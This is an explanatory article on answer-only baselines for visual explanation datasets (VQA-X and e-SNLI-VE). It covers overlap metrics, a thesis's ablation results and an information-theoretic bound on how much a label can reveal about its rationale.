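# Answer-only baselines for explanation datasets: how the number of possible answers affects what a label reveals about its rationale

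## What is an explanation dataset, and what is an answer-only baseline?

An explanation dataset is a set of tasks in which each correct answer comes with a reason in ordinary language. Researchers use them to train models to justify their answers, and to score the justifications. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of the field, counts 65 datasets with textual explanations. Some only mark words in the input, and some require annotators to follow a fixed structure. The rest contain free-text explanations, which people write in their own words, rarely in more than a few sentences. Many papers call these free-text explanations rationales.

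An answer-only baseline is a model that learns to write the explanation from the answer alone, without the evidence behind it, such as the question, text or image. It helps show what a score on an explanation dataset means. If its explanations score nearly as well as those of a model with full access to the task, then a model can get most of that score without the evidence. How well the baseline can do depends on how much an answer reveals about its explanation, which depends partly on how many different answers the dataset has. VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE, two datasets of explanations about photographs, are useful to compare because VQA-X has over a thousand different answers and e-SNLI-VE has three.

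### Two datasets

VQA-X is a dataset for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected explanations for existing questions and answers. For a photograph of people with motorcycles that carry a "Vancouver Police" banner, the question is "Can these people arrest someone?", the answer is "yes", and the explanation is "Because they are Vancouver police". Other answers are more specific, such as "tennis" or "surfing". To avoid questions with hardly anything to explain, such as the colour of a banana, Park and colleagues looked for questions that a person would need to be at least nine years old to answer.

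A dataset's label space is the set of distinct answers that can occur in it ("label" and "answer" mean the same thing here). The 32,886 question-answer pairs in VQA-X contain 1,236 distinct answers. Models often choose from a longer list. For example, *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that includes both datasets, sets up the VQA-X task with 3,129 answer classes.

In e-SNLI-VE, the model receives a photograph and a sentence (the hypothesis) and must choose one of three labels. "Entailment" means the photograph shows that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" means it shows that the hypothesis is false, and "neutral" means it shows neither. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the first version of the dataset, gives the example of a photograph of a man cooking in his apartment. The hypothesis is "An Asian man is cooking dumplings"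 and the label is neutral. The annotator wrote that the man was cooking, "but the picture isn't clear enough to see he's making dumplings".

Most of the explanations in e-SNLI-VE were originally written for photo captions rather than photographs. SNLI, a large text dataset, pairs these captions with hypotheses, and e-SNLI later added explanations to the pairs. Researchers created e-SNLI-VE by replacing each caption with the photograph it described and keeping the explanation, which sometimes fits the photograph poorly. For the same photograph of the man cooking, the hypothesis "An Asian man is cooking" came with the explanation "Cooking in his apartment is cooking", which is reasonable given the caption but useless for the picture. When Kayser and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, they judged only 42% of the explanations to be both correct and relevant after a simple merge of photographs and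 explanations, and they filtered out many of the bad ones. Their version has over 430,000 examples. In their human evaluation, raters thought 82.8% of its explanations justified the answer at least weakly, compared with 91.4% for VQA-X.

### How people write the explanations

Annotators usually start from the correct answer. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave crowd workers the caption, the hypothesis and the label. The workers highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of them. Automatic checks blocked explanations that merely copied the caption or the hypothesis. Park and colleagues also gave annotators the answer for ACT-X, a companion to VQA-X about recognising activities. The annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..", with the correct activity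 filled in, and were told not to name the activity again.

Part of e-SNLI-VE is an exception. The dataset replaced captions with photographs, which show more than their captions, and this made many neutral labels wrong. Do and colleagues therefore had workers choose a new label for each neutral pair in the validation and test sets and then explain their choice. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend this approach where it is feasible, because an annotator who doubts an assigned label may be able to do little more than guess at the reason for it. There can be considerable doubt about the right label. When three of the e-SNLI-VE researchers independently labelled the same 100 examples, all three agreed on only 54.

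The usual procedure matters for the answer-only baseline because the writer can see the answer while writing the explanation. Someone justifying the answer "tennis" tends to mention things associated with tennis, whatever else is in the photograph.

### What the overlap metrics compare

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often score a generated explanation by its similarity to a human-written one, called the reference. They usually measure this with overlap metrics, several of which come from machine translation or image captioning.

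In *METEOR*, Banerjee and Lavie (2005) describe BLEU's main component as precision, the proportion of single words and longer word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference. BLEU does not directly measure how much of the reference the output covers, and instead penalizes outputs that are too short.

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to repair this. It matches the two sentences word by word and accepts identical words, words with the same stem, and synonyms. It then computes precision P (the share of the output's words that have a match) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that have one), and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

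F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR lowers the score by up to half when the matching words are scattered. The penalty is 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matching words, and the final score is F × (1 − penalty). When there are several references, METEOR uses the highest score.

CIDEr, which comes from image captioning, also compares short word sequences, but it gives less weight to those that are common across the dataset. A shared "tennis rackets" therefore counts for more than a shared "there is a". BERTScore doesn't require words to match. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a master's thesis on explanations for both datasets, describes it as a comparison of vectors. The language model BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and BERTScore measures how closely the numbers for the two sentences align.

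This kind of scoring can favor an explanation that could be guessed from the answer over a correct one that draws on the photograph. One VQA-X question is "What sport are they playing?", with the answer "tennis" and the reference "they are holding tennis rackets inside the court". Suppose that a model writes "they are holding tennis rackets", which anyone could have guessed from the word "tennis". All five words match, so P is 1, and they cover five of the eight words in the reference, so R is 0.625. The original METEOR formula gives about 0.65. Suppose that another model uses the photograph and correctly writes "a net divides the two players". Only "the" matches, and the score is about 0.06.

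A question can have many good explanations, but a reference records only one of them. Kayser and colleagues give the example of the question "Is the girl happy?", answered "yes". Someone could point to her big smile or to the goal her team has just scored, and the two explanations would share almost no words. More references help a little, and both VQA-X and e-SNLI have three for each validation and test example. Yet people who explain the same e-SNLI label often choose different words. When Camburu and colleagues scored the third human explanation against the other two, the BLEU score was only 22.51. One of their models scored 22.40, although only about 35% of its explanations were correct in the sample they graded by hand. They concluded that BLEU was not reliable for this task.

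The other metrics are somewhat better. Kayser and colleagues compared ten automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. The best score, BERTScore, had a rank correlation of 0.293 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations also vary by dataset. METEOR's was 0.438 on VQA-X and 0.186 on e-SNLI-VE, so a METEOR score is weaker evidence of quality on e-SNLI-VE.

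Even a metric that matched human ratings perfectly would measure only plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Comparing an explanation with a human-written sentence cannot measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer.

### From hypothesis-only models to the answer-only baseline

A partial-input baseline is a model given only part of the input, to test whether the task needs the rest. The idea became prominent in natural language inference, the text-only form of the entailment task, where a written premise replaces the photograph. In principle, judging whether a premise supports a hypothesis requires reading the premise. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI with the premise hidden, and Camburu and colleagues report that it still got 67% of the labels right. Random guessing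 among the three roughly equal classes would get about a third right.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets at about the same time, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI it reached 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label.

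A classifier can predict many SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone because of how people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label, and they tended to use certain words for certain labels. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradictions, and "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. A classifier could learn these associations and do well without inferring anything from the caption. Poliak and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should report a hypothesis-only score for SNLI and its successor, Multi-NLI. An accuracy of 80% is much less impressive against a baseline of 69% than against one of 34%.

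Camburu and colleagues tested whether explanations had the same weakness. They trained a model to write the e-SNLI explanation from the hypothesis alone and graded its first 100 test outputs by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete reasons. The explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. A classifier with the same encoder, also restricted to the hypothesis, got 66 of the same 100 labels right. They took this to suggest that shortcuts are about ten times less useful for explanations than for labels, at least with that architecture. The result is reassuring about correctness as judged by people, but less informative about overlap metrics, which also reward stock phrases and likely nouns. The test also did not give the model the label to work from.

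An answer-only baseline is a model that generates an explanation from the answer alone, without the photograph, question or hypothesis. It learns from pairs of answers and human explanations. Researchers score its explanations with the same metrics they use for a full-input model, which receives the task input as well as the answer. In Ambsdorf's experiments, the baseline reached about four fifths of the full model's METEOR score on VQA-X and less than half on e-SNLI-VE.

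This kind of test measures label-to-explanation leakage, which is how predictable the explanation is from the answer alone. In most papers, "label leakage" instead means explanation-to-label leakage, which is how far the explanation alone reveals the answer. In one example from e-SNLI-VE, the hypothesis is "A dog is playing with a cat", the label is contradiction, and the explanation is that a running man is quite different from a dog playing with a cat. A reader given only the label could not guess that the explanation would involve a running man, a dog or a cat, so label-to-explanation leakage is low. Explanation-to-label leakage is high because the explanation alone makes the label easy to guess.

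## What happened when a model saw only the answer on VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE?

Ambsdorf trained an answer-only baseline on both datasets. On VQA-X it reached a METEOR score of 17.97 out of 100, compared with 20.56 for the same model with full access to the task. On e-SNLI-VE the baseline reached 8.75, compared with 19.24 for the full model.

The baseline was a minor part of a project about faithfulness. Ambsdorf suspected that models often build explanations from the question and the predicted answer, without using the information that led to the answer. He therefore took an existing model, removed some inputs to the part that writes explanations, and retrained it. The answer-only version had the fewest inputs.

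### How e-UG produces an explanation

The existing model was e-UG, which Kayser and colleagues built for the e-ViL benchmark. The first of its two parts is UNITER, a neural network pretrained on images and text together, which predicts the answer. An object detector picks out regions of the photograph, and UNITER converts each region and each piece of the question into a list of numbers that depends on all the other regions and pieces. A single final layer turns these lists, UNITER's features, into a score for every possible answer.

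The second part is GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, which writes the explanation. It receives UNITER's features, along with the question (or, on e-SNLI-VE, the hypothesis) and the predicted answer as plain text. GPT-2 then adds one word or word fragment at a time, always choosing the most likely next one (greedy decoding). Its developers had already trained it on about 40 gigabytes of web pages, so it probably associated surfing with waves before it was trained on any VQA-X explanations.

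Kayser and colleagues designed e-UG to tie explanations more closely to the photograph. An earlier model, RVT, gave GPT-2 no information about the image except a list of detected objects. Human raters gave RVT's explanations an average of 62.8 out of 100 across the benchmark, slightly more than they gave the explanations of two models that had richer image features but did not use GPT-2. Kayser and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-2 could learn to write convincing explanations with little information from the image. e-UG's explanations averaged 68.5, and human-written explanations averaged 79.3.

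### Removing the inputs

In e-UG, GPT-2 gets some of the same information twice, as plain text and through UNITER's features. The features reflect the question, and they should also reveal the answer because only one layer separates them from it. Ambsdorf reasoned that GPT-2 could do without the text, and that removing it would force GPT-2 to rely on the features used to predict the answer. One version dropped the question text, another dropped the answer text, and a third dropped both, leaving only the features.

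Ambsdorf also tried the opposite, with one version that had the question and answer text but no features. GPT-2's only information about the photograph was what the answer implied. The answer-only baseline dropped the question as well.

UNITER received the photograph and the question in every version. The answer-only baseline therefore lacked them only when it wrote the explanation, and its answers were about as accurate as those of the other versions (78.88% on e-SNLI-VE and 80.17% on VQA-X). Ambsdorf trained each version until three passes through the data brought no improvement on the validation set, then kept the checkpoint with the best combined results for answers and explanations.

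At test time GPT-2 received the answer that UNITER had predicted. According to the thesis, the models wrote explanations only when that answer was correct, so the baseline never explained a wrong answer. This filtering is common. *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) distinguishes it from "unfiltered" scoring, which counts every explanation whether or not the answer is right.

In practice, the baseline worked from correct answers, on the roughly 80% of test questions that UNITER answered correctly. As Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, a VQA-X question can have several acceptable answers, each worth between a third of a point and a full point. GPT-2 might therefore sometimes have explained an acceptable answer other than the one the annotator had in mind.

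Filtering also means that the versions were not all scored on the same test examples. For one photograph with the hypothesis "there is a group of people waiting outside", the version without answer text predicted "neutral" when the label was entailment, so it produced no explanation. The other five versions got the label right and explained it. Every version was about 80% accurate, so the sets of examples must overlap heavily, but the differences between the sets could be enough to explain small differences in scores.

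### The scores

Before removing anything, Ambsdorf retrained the full model with the published settings. On e-SNLI-VE its answers were 79.15% accurate, close to the 79.5% that Kayser and colleagues had reported. On VQA-X its accuracy was 77.5%, down from the reported 80.5%.

The attempt failed on VCR, the third dataset in the benchmark, which has multiple-choice questions about film scenes. Accuracy was 35.1%, half the reported 69.8% and not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Ambsdorf had used the separate VCR version of UNITER that Kayser and colleagues recommend in their code's instructions. When Ambsdorf asked about the problem, e-UG's first author suggested that the documented limit on input length might be too low for VCR, where the four options follow the question. Ambsdorf had not been able to check this by the time of writing and left VCR out. This was a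 particular loss for the answer-only comparison, because VCR answers are short sentences, such as "1 is confronting 3" (the numbers stand for people in the image), and might reveal even more about their explanations than an answer like "tennis".

The table gives the results for the two remaining datasets. The first row gives the scores Kayser and colleagues reported, and the other rows come from Ambsdorf's training runs.

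| Version | What GPT-2 received | e-SNLI-VE METEOR | e-SNLI-VE BERTScore | VQA-X METEOR | VQA-X BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, reported | features, question, answer | 19.6 | 81.7 | 22.1 | 87.0 |
| Full model, retrained | features, question, answer | 19.24 | 81.56 | 20.56 | 86.37 |
| No question text | features, answer | 19.33 | 81.43 | 20.93 | 86.07 |
| No answer text | features, question | 19.58 | 81.58 | 22.10 | 86.64 |
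| Features only | features | 19.39 | 81.61 | 20.66 | 85.95 |
| No features | question, answer | 19.15 | 81.19 | 21.63 | 86.61 |
| Answer only | answer | 8.75 | 75.02 | 17.97 | 83.43 |

All the retrained versions except the answer-only baseline scored about the same. Their METEOR scores were within half a point of each other on e-SNLI-VE and within about a point and a half on VQA-X. Ambsdorf concluded that the extra question and answer text was redundant, at least as measured by these metrics.

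The thesis also gives the baseline's scores as percentages of the full model's reported scores. The next table shows these percentages, recomputed, alongside those for the retrained model.

| Answer-only score as a share of | e-SNLI-VE METEOR | e-SNLI-VE BERTScore | VQA-X METEOR | VQA-X BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, reported | 44.6% | 91.8% | 81.3% | 95.9% |
| Full model, retrained | 45.5% | 92.0% | 87.4% | 96.6% |

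The thesis gives 95.13% for BERTScore on VQA-X, which does not follow from its results. That figure would require the full model to score about 87.7, and no version scored that high. This small error does not affect the conclusions.

The choice of comparison model matters more for METEOR on VQA-X. The retrained model is the natural choice because Ambsdorf trained it the same way as the baseline, but it had the lowest METEOR score of the five versions that received more than the answer. Against the highest-scoring version, the one without answer text, the baseline's share drops back to 81%.

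Ambsdorf trained each version only once, so it is hard to know which comparison is more representative. UNITER's answer accuracy on VQA-X ranged from 77.5% to 80.17% even though its inputs and design were the same in every version, which Ambsdorf attributed mostly to random variation in training. It seems safest to say that the baseline reached between 81% and 87% of the full model's METEOR score on VQA-X, and about 45% on e-SNLI-VE. This sort of random variation is far too small to explain the difference between the datasets.

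The high BERTScore percentages are misleading because a fluent English sentence apparently gets most of the available points whatever it is about. The baseline scored 75.02 even on e-SNLI-VE, where it had almost no information to use. The gaps in points are more informative. The baseline was 6.54 points behind the retrained model on e-SNLI-VE and 2.94 behind on VQA-X, while the other retrained versions were all within 0.7 points of each other on either dataset.

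The thesis's appendix has results for seven more metrics, and the baseline came closer to the full model on VQA-X than on e-SNLI-VE in all of them. The contrast was largest for CIDEr, where the baseline got 15% of the full model's score on e-SNLI-VE and 80% on VQA-X. CIDEr penalizes a model that repeats itself, because it gives common phrases little weight. For BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words, the shares were 25% and 82%. The appendix figures for the full model on VQA-X differ slightly from those in the main results, but not by enough to matter here.

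### One sentence for each answer

Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so the answer-only baseline produces exactly one explanation for each answer. On e-SNLI-VE, it can therefore produce at most three different explanations for the 14,740 test examples.

In one example from the thesis, the hypothesis is "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette", and the photograph apparently shows someone on a horse. The full model explained that a person cannot ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. The answer-only baseline wrote "A man cannot be sitting and standing at the same time", its stock sentence for contradiction. Its stock sentence for entailment is "A man is a person".

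These sentences are good guesses about how people explain the labels. Many contradictions in e-SNLI-VE involve someone who cannot do two things at once, and many entailments replace a specific word with a more general one. If an annotator had written the full model's sentence about the horse and the omelette, the stock sentence would share eight of its eleven words with the annotator's ("a", "cannot", "be", "and", "at", "the", "same", "time") and score about 51 out of 100 under the original METEOR formula. The baseline's actual average of 8.75 suggests that human explanations seldom follow the template so closely.

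The thesis's discussion after the results says that the "NA baseline" simply learned approximate rationales for the answer classes, but "NA" is almost certainly a typing error for "OA", the answer-only version. NA stands for the version with no answer text, which could use the features and the question and had the highest METEOR scores of all the retrained versions. The description fits only OA, and the thesis says the same thing about OA a few paragraphs earlier.

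On VQA-X the baseline also has one sentence for each answer, but there are far more answers, and many of them name the activity or object that the explanation is about. Kayser and colleagues had written a year earlier that many VQA-X explanations were trivial, and gave the example of a woman who is surfing "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard". Anyone who knows that the answer is "surfing" could write that without seeing the photograph. Ambsdorf's baseline measured how well such guesses do across the whole dataset.

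An explanation guessed from the answer alone can be plausible but wrong about the photograph. Kayser and colleagues point out that a person riding a surfboard on a wave is usually a good explanation for "surfing", but the picture might show a dog. This error would barely lower an overlap score. If the reference were "a dog is riding a wave on a surfboard" and the model wrote "a person" instead of "a dog", eight of the nine words would match.

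### Explanations without the photograph

The version with no features, which had only the question and answer text, shows this weakness clearly. It scored 19.15 METEOR on e-SNLI-VE, almost the same as the full model's 19.24, and 21.63 on VQA-X, about a point more than the full model. Yet its explanations contained details that could not have come from its input. The full model's explanation put the people waiting outside on the sidewalk, while the explanation from the version without features put them in a park. In the diner example, the latter version's explanation was that nobody can be at a diner and a restaurant at the same time, although a diner is a restaurant.

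Ambsdorf read examples and found that this version often added information that neither the photograph nor the text supported. METEOR and BERTScore did not reflect this. Some of the appendix metrics differed slightly on e-SNLI-VE, where CIDEr fell from 84.2 for the full model to 79.2 for the version without features. On VQA-X, however, the version without features had the higher CIDEr score (68.2 against 66.7), so CIDEr does not reliably measure invented details either.

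Nearly all of the gap between the baseline and the full model on e-SNLI-VE came from the baseline's lack of the hypothesis. Adding the hypothesis to the answer raised METEOR from 8.75 to 19.15, and adding UNITER's features raised it by only another 0.09. This is less surprising given that the e-SNLI annotators' explanations had to include at least half of the words they highlighted. A model that copies words from the hypothesis into a suitable template will match many of those words. The photograph still contributed indirectly, because UNITER used it to predict the answer.

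Human raters would probably have been less forgiving. Kayser and colleagues asked people to mark the shortcomings of generated explanations, and the raters flagged 15.9% of e-UG's explanations and 20.4% of RVT's as untrue to the image. Nobody rated the explanations from Ambsdorf's versions, and Ambsdorf acknowledges in the thesis that its findings on quality need human evaluation. It is therefore unclear how much worse the explanations without features were, or how many of the answer-only explanations on VQA-X people would have accepted.

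Plüster and colleagues did collect human ratings shortly afterwards, but for a different model with access to the photograph. In direct comparisons, raters preferred its explanations to the human-written ones on both VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE. This is another reason to be cautious about overlap metrics, which treat the human-written explanation as the ideal.

### The faithfulness results

Ambsdorf's main measure of faithfulness assumes that a model should use the same parts of the input for its answer and its explanation. Integrated Gradients estimates how much each word and image region contributed to an output. Ambsdorf applied it to the answer and to the explanation, then compared the two sets of contributions using cosine similarity. After rescaling, 1 means the same inputs mattered in the same proportions, 0.5 means the two patterns are unrelated, and 0 means they are opposites.

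On e-SNLI-VE the results partly matched expectations. The language score rose from 0.524 for the full model to 0.646 for the features-only version, while the image score stayed close to 0.5 throughout. On VQA-X the full model had the highest combined score, 0.579, and removing the redundant text lowered it. Most of these scores are close to 0.5, which suggests that the model's answers and explanations relied on largely different inputs. Two further measures tested how the model's confidence in its answer changed when it lost or kept the inputs that mattered for the explanation. Their results mostly disagreed with those of the first measure. Ambsdorf suspected that VQA-X might be too small for its number of answers, and that the measures might work better for models that are already quite faithful.

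Ambsdorf could not compute any of these scores for the answer-only baseline, because GPT-2, which wrote the explanations, and UNITER, which produced the answers, shared no inputs. But the baseline's explanations could not describe how UNITER reached an answer, since GPT-2 saw only the answer itself. It still reached over 80% of the full model's METEOR score on VQA-X.

### Does the number of answers explain the difference?

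Ambsdorf notes that e-SNLI-VE has three possible answers and VQA-X has 3,129, and concludes that on VQA-X "the answer alone contains significantly more information about the expected explanation". An answer like "surfing" narrows the subject to a handful of likely words, while "contradiction" can apply to any statement that doesn't match its photograph, whatever the subject.

UNITER can choose from 3,129 answers, but only 1,236 distinct answers occur in VQA-X, according to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025). That is still about 400 times as many as in e-SNLI-VE, so the lower count doesn't weaken the argument. Counting answers is also a crude measure, because common answers such as "yes" reveal much less about the rationale than "surfing" does.

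A bigger problem is that the datasets differ in other ways that could also affect the baseline. According to *CLEVR-X* (2022), which introduces another explanation dataset, VQA-X has about three reference explanations for each test question, while e-SNLI-VE has one for each validation example, even though the original e-SNLI had three. METEOR scores an explanation against the reference it matches best, so a guess on VQA-X has about three chances to match. Extra references help the full model too, but they may help a generic explanation more, because at least one of three annotators is likely to have written the obvious explanation.

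The explanations in VQA-X are also shorter, averaging about 11 words compared with nearly 15 in e-SNLI-VE, so they have less room for details that a guess would miss. The training set is much larger for e-SNLI-VE, with about 400,000 examples compared with fewer than 30,000 for VQA-X. A full model can learn a great deal from the additional data about how to use the hypothesis, but a baseline that can produce only three sentences can gain little from it. This would widen the gap between the full model and the baseline on e-SNLI-VE regardless of what the labels reveal.

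The number of possible answers is still the most natural explanation, given the stock sentences and the size of the difference. But Ambsdorf tested one type of model on two datasets, which is not enough to separate this effect from the others. The thesis also doesn't test GPT-2 with no input. Without input, the model would produce the same sentence for every example, and its score would show how much of the 17.97 on VQA-X comes from phrasing that most of the explanations share and how much comes from knowing the answer.

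## How much can an answer reveal about its explanation?

Ambsdorf's results do not settle whether the number of answers caused the difference between VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE. Information theory can still show how large the effect could be, because it gives an upper bound on how much an answer can reveal about its explanation. This bound rises with the number of possible answers.

### The ceiling

Entropy measures average uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If each answer a has probability p(a), the entropy of the answer A is

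H(A) = the sum over all answers of p(a) × log2(1/p(a))

Entropy is highest, at log2 K bits, when all K answers are equally likely. For example, eight equally likely answers have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them.

The entropy of the explanation, H(E), works the same way, with whole sentences in place of answers. H(E|A) is the average uncertainty about the explanation for someone who knows the answer. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

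I(A;E) = H(E) − H(E|A)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the explanation reduces uncertainty about the answer by the same number of bits. It therefore also equals H(A) − H(A|E). Since H(A|E) cannot be negative,

I(A;E) ≤ H(A) ≤ log2 K

An answer can reveal at most 1.58 bits about its explanation when there are three possible labels, as in e-SNLI-VE. The maximum is 7.64 bits for 200 labels, 8.63 bits for the 397 activities in ACT-X, and 11.61 bits for the 3,129 answer classes used with VQA-X. Doubling the number of possible answers raises the maximum by only one bit, so the maximum for VQA-X is only about seven times that for e-SNLI-VE, even though it has about a thousand times as many classes.

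Suppose a typical explanation has ten words and an entropy of 40 bits. Three labels could then account for at most 4% of the uncertainty about the explanation, and 3,129 answers for at most 29%. The 40-bit figure is invented, but any realistic entropy for a whole sentence would be far above the 1.58-bit maximum for three labels.

The e-SNLI-VE test set is 38.8% contradictions, 25.8% neutral and 35.4% entailments, according to Kayser and colleagues, which gives an entropy of 1.56 bits, close to the ceiling of 1.58 for three labels. For the text-only e-SNLI, *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) reports that a model trained to predict the label from the human explanation alone was right 97.67% of the time. By Fano's inequality, H(A|E) is then at most about 0.18 bits, so the mutual information is at least about 1.4 bits out of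 a possible 1.58.

So an e-SNLI label reveals nearly as much about its explanation as a label with three possible values can. That limit is low, so the label still leaves almost all of the explanation undetermined.

### What the answer leaves open

Let X be the rest of the input, meaning the photograph and the question or hypothesis. Applying the definition of mutual information twice, once for the answer and once for the input, splits the uncertainty about the explanation into three parts (this is the chain rule):

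H(E) = I(A;E) + I(X;E|A) + H(E|A,X)

I(A;E) is the information the answer gives about the explanation. If the answer is "tennis", the explanation will probably mention rackets or a court. I(X;E|A) is the information the input adds once the answer is known, such as that a net divides the two players. H(E|A,X) is the uncertainty about the explanation that remains once both are known. For example, an annotator justifying the answer that a girl is happy could mention her smile or her team's goal, and nothing in the task determines which.

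The number of answers limits only I(A;E). A dataset whose annotators word their explanations unpredictably will have a large H(E|A,X), which lowers the scores of both the baseline and the full-input model. This is a reason to compare the two scores instead of looking at the baseline's alone.

Overlap metrics follow this split only loosely, because bits do not all affect the score equally. For example, bits that help a model choose specific nouns raise CIDEr more than bits that help it choose a stock phrase.

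### How often a guess can be right

Because an answer-only baseline with greedy decoding has at most K different sentences, there is a limit on how often it can reproduce the human explanation word for word. Let f(a) be its sentence for answer a, and let p_max be the probability of the commonest explanation in the dataset. The baseline is right when the answer is a and the explanation is f(a), so

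exact-match rate = sum over a of P(A = a and E = f(a)) ≤ sum over a of P(E = f(a)) ≤ K × p_max

The first inequality holds because an explanation cannot occur with a particular answer more often than it occurs overall. The second holds because no explanation has a probability above p_max. Random sampling would produce more varied sentences, but on average it would not match more often than always choosing the best sentence for each answer.

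The same limit appears in security research on how much an observation can help an adversary guess a secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) proves that an observation with K possible values can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most K. The paper also shows that the limit holds for any non-negative score, including scores that give partial credit.

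The limit therefore also applies to METEOR if the final score is an average over examples. With K possible answers, the best answer-only baseline can score at most K times as much as the best single sentence repeated for every example. Ambsdorf's baseline scored 8.75 on e-SNLI-VE, which has three labels, so some fixed sentence would have scored at least 2.9 on the same examples. On VQA-X the limit is almost useless because, even with only a few hundred answers, the best fixed sentence could score anywhere from close to zero to close to the baseline's 17.97.

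Many labels make leakage possible but do not guarantee it. Suppose a dataset has eight equally likely explanations, so H(E) is 3 bits, and consider three ways of labelling them.

| Labels | Mutual information | Best exact-match rate | Limit (K × p_max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labels, each covering four explanations | 1 bit | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 8 labels, each matched to one explanation | 3 bits | always right | always right |
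| 8 labels, unrelated to the explanations | 0 bits | 1 in 8 | always right |

An answer-only baseline does worse with eight labels unrelated to the explanations than with two informative ones. Even a million possible answers would not help anyone guess an explanation if they were serial numbers assigned at random.

One labelling can also provide more bits than another but allow fewer correct guesses. Issa and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work on computer security. In a small version of it, there are 256 equally likely explanations. One labelling gives 32 of them a unique label each and puts the other 224 under a single catch-all label. It provides about 1.2 bits on average, because the catch-all label applies seven times out of eight. Another labelling divides the explanations into four equal groups and provides 2 bits. The best guess identifies the exact explanation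 13% of the time with the catch-all labelling and under 2% of the time with the four equal groups.

A dataset where most answers are "yes" or "no" and a few are very specific could resemble the catch-all case. An answer-only baseline on it would write some explanations almost perfectly and most of them badly, and an average score would not show the difference.

### Why 3,129 is the wrong number

The figure of 3,129 answers comes from a convention for training models. Terao, Tamaki and colleagues (2020), in *Which visual questions are difficult to answer?*, follow earlier work in keeping every answer that occurs at least eight times in the training data of VQA v2, the much larger dataset from which VQA-X takes its questions. They mention that other researchers use lists of 3,000 or 1,000 answers. Park and colleagues used the 3,000 most frequent answers for their model. The value of log2 K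 therefore depends on the choice of list, even though the explanations stay the same.

Counting only the 1,236 answers that occur in VQA-X gives a better estimate of the ceiling, lowering it from 11.61 to 10.27 bits. The test set has 1,968 question-answer pairs but only 272 distinct answers, so the ceiling there is 8.09 bits. An answer-only baseline given the annotated answers could therefore write at most 272 different explanations for the test set, or about one for every seven questions.

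Even these counts treat a common answer and a rare one as equals. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 answers, with "yes" and "no" making up a quarter of the examples each and the other 998 sharing the remaining half equally. Then

H(A) = 2 × 0.25 × log2(4) + 0.5 × log2(1,996) ≈ 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 bits

If all 1,000 answers were equally likely, the entropy would be almost 10 bits. The effective number of answers is 2 to the power of the entropy, which is how many equally likely answers would have the same entropy. It is about 90 for these 1,000 answers. For the e-SNLI-VE test set it is 2.96, close to the actual count of three labels.

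Visual question answering has this kind of skew. *VQA* (2015) reports that "yes" made up 22.82% of the answers in the original dataset and "no" 15.35%. The next most common answer, "2", made up 3.22%, and "tennis" 0.44%. If a list of 3,129 answers had the same shares of "yes" and "no", its entropy would be at most about 8.5 bits, even if all the other answers were equally common. That is an effective number of about 365 answers.

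The true figure is probably lower, because the other answers are not equally likely either. Terao and colleagues trained a model on VQA v2 with the question blanked out, so it had to predict answers from the photograph alone. Its predictions had an average entropy of about 6 bits, equivalent to roughly 66 equally likely answers. This is only a rough guide to VQA-X. Seeing the photograph would lower the model's uncertainty about the answer, and Park and colleagues selected harder questions that may have a different mix of answers. Still, both calculations suggest that the effective number is in the tens or low hundreds.

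VQA-X is therefore closer to e-SNLI-VE than their answer counts (3,129 and 3) imply. At 6 bits, its ceiling would still be about four times as high.

An average also hides differences between individual answers. By Bayes' rule, learning that the answer is *a* can make any particular explanation at most 1/p(*a*) times as likely as before, where p(*a*) is the probability of that answer. With the shares in the original VQA data, the answer "yes" could make an explanation at most 4.4 times as likely, and "tennis" could make it up to 227 times as likely. If VQA-X is similar, the answer-only baseline learns mostly from specific answers such as "tennis" and learns little from the answers to yes-or-no questions.

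### Options per question and answers overall

For multiple-choice datasets, the count that matters is the number of answer options across the whole dataset, not the number per question. CoS-E is a dataset of explanations for everyday questions such as "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the annotator's explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". Each question has three options in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11, but unlike the labels in e-SNLI, the options change from question to question. Wiegreffe and colleagues count 6,387 answer options across version 1.0 and 12,992 across version 1.11.

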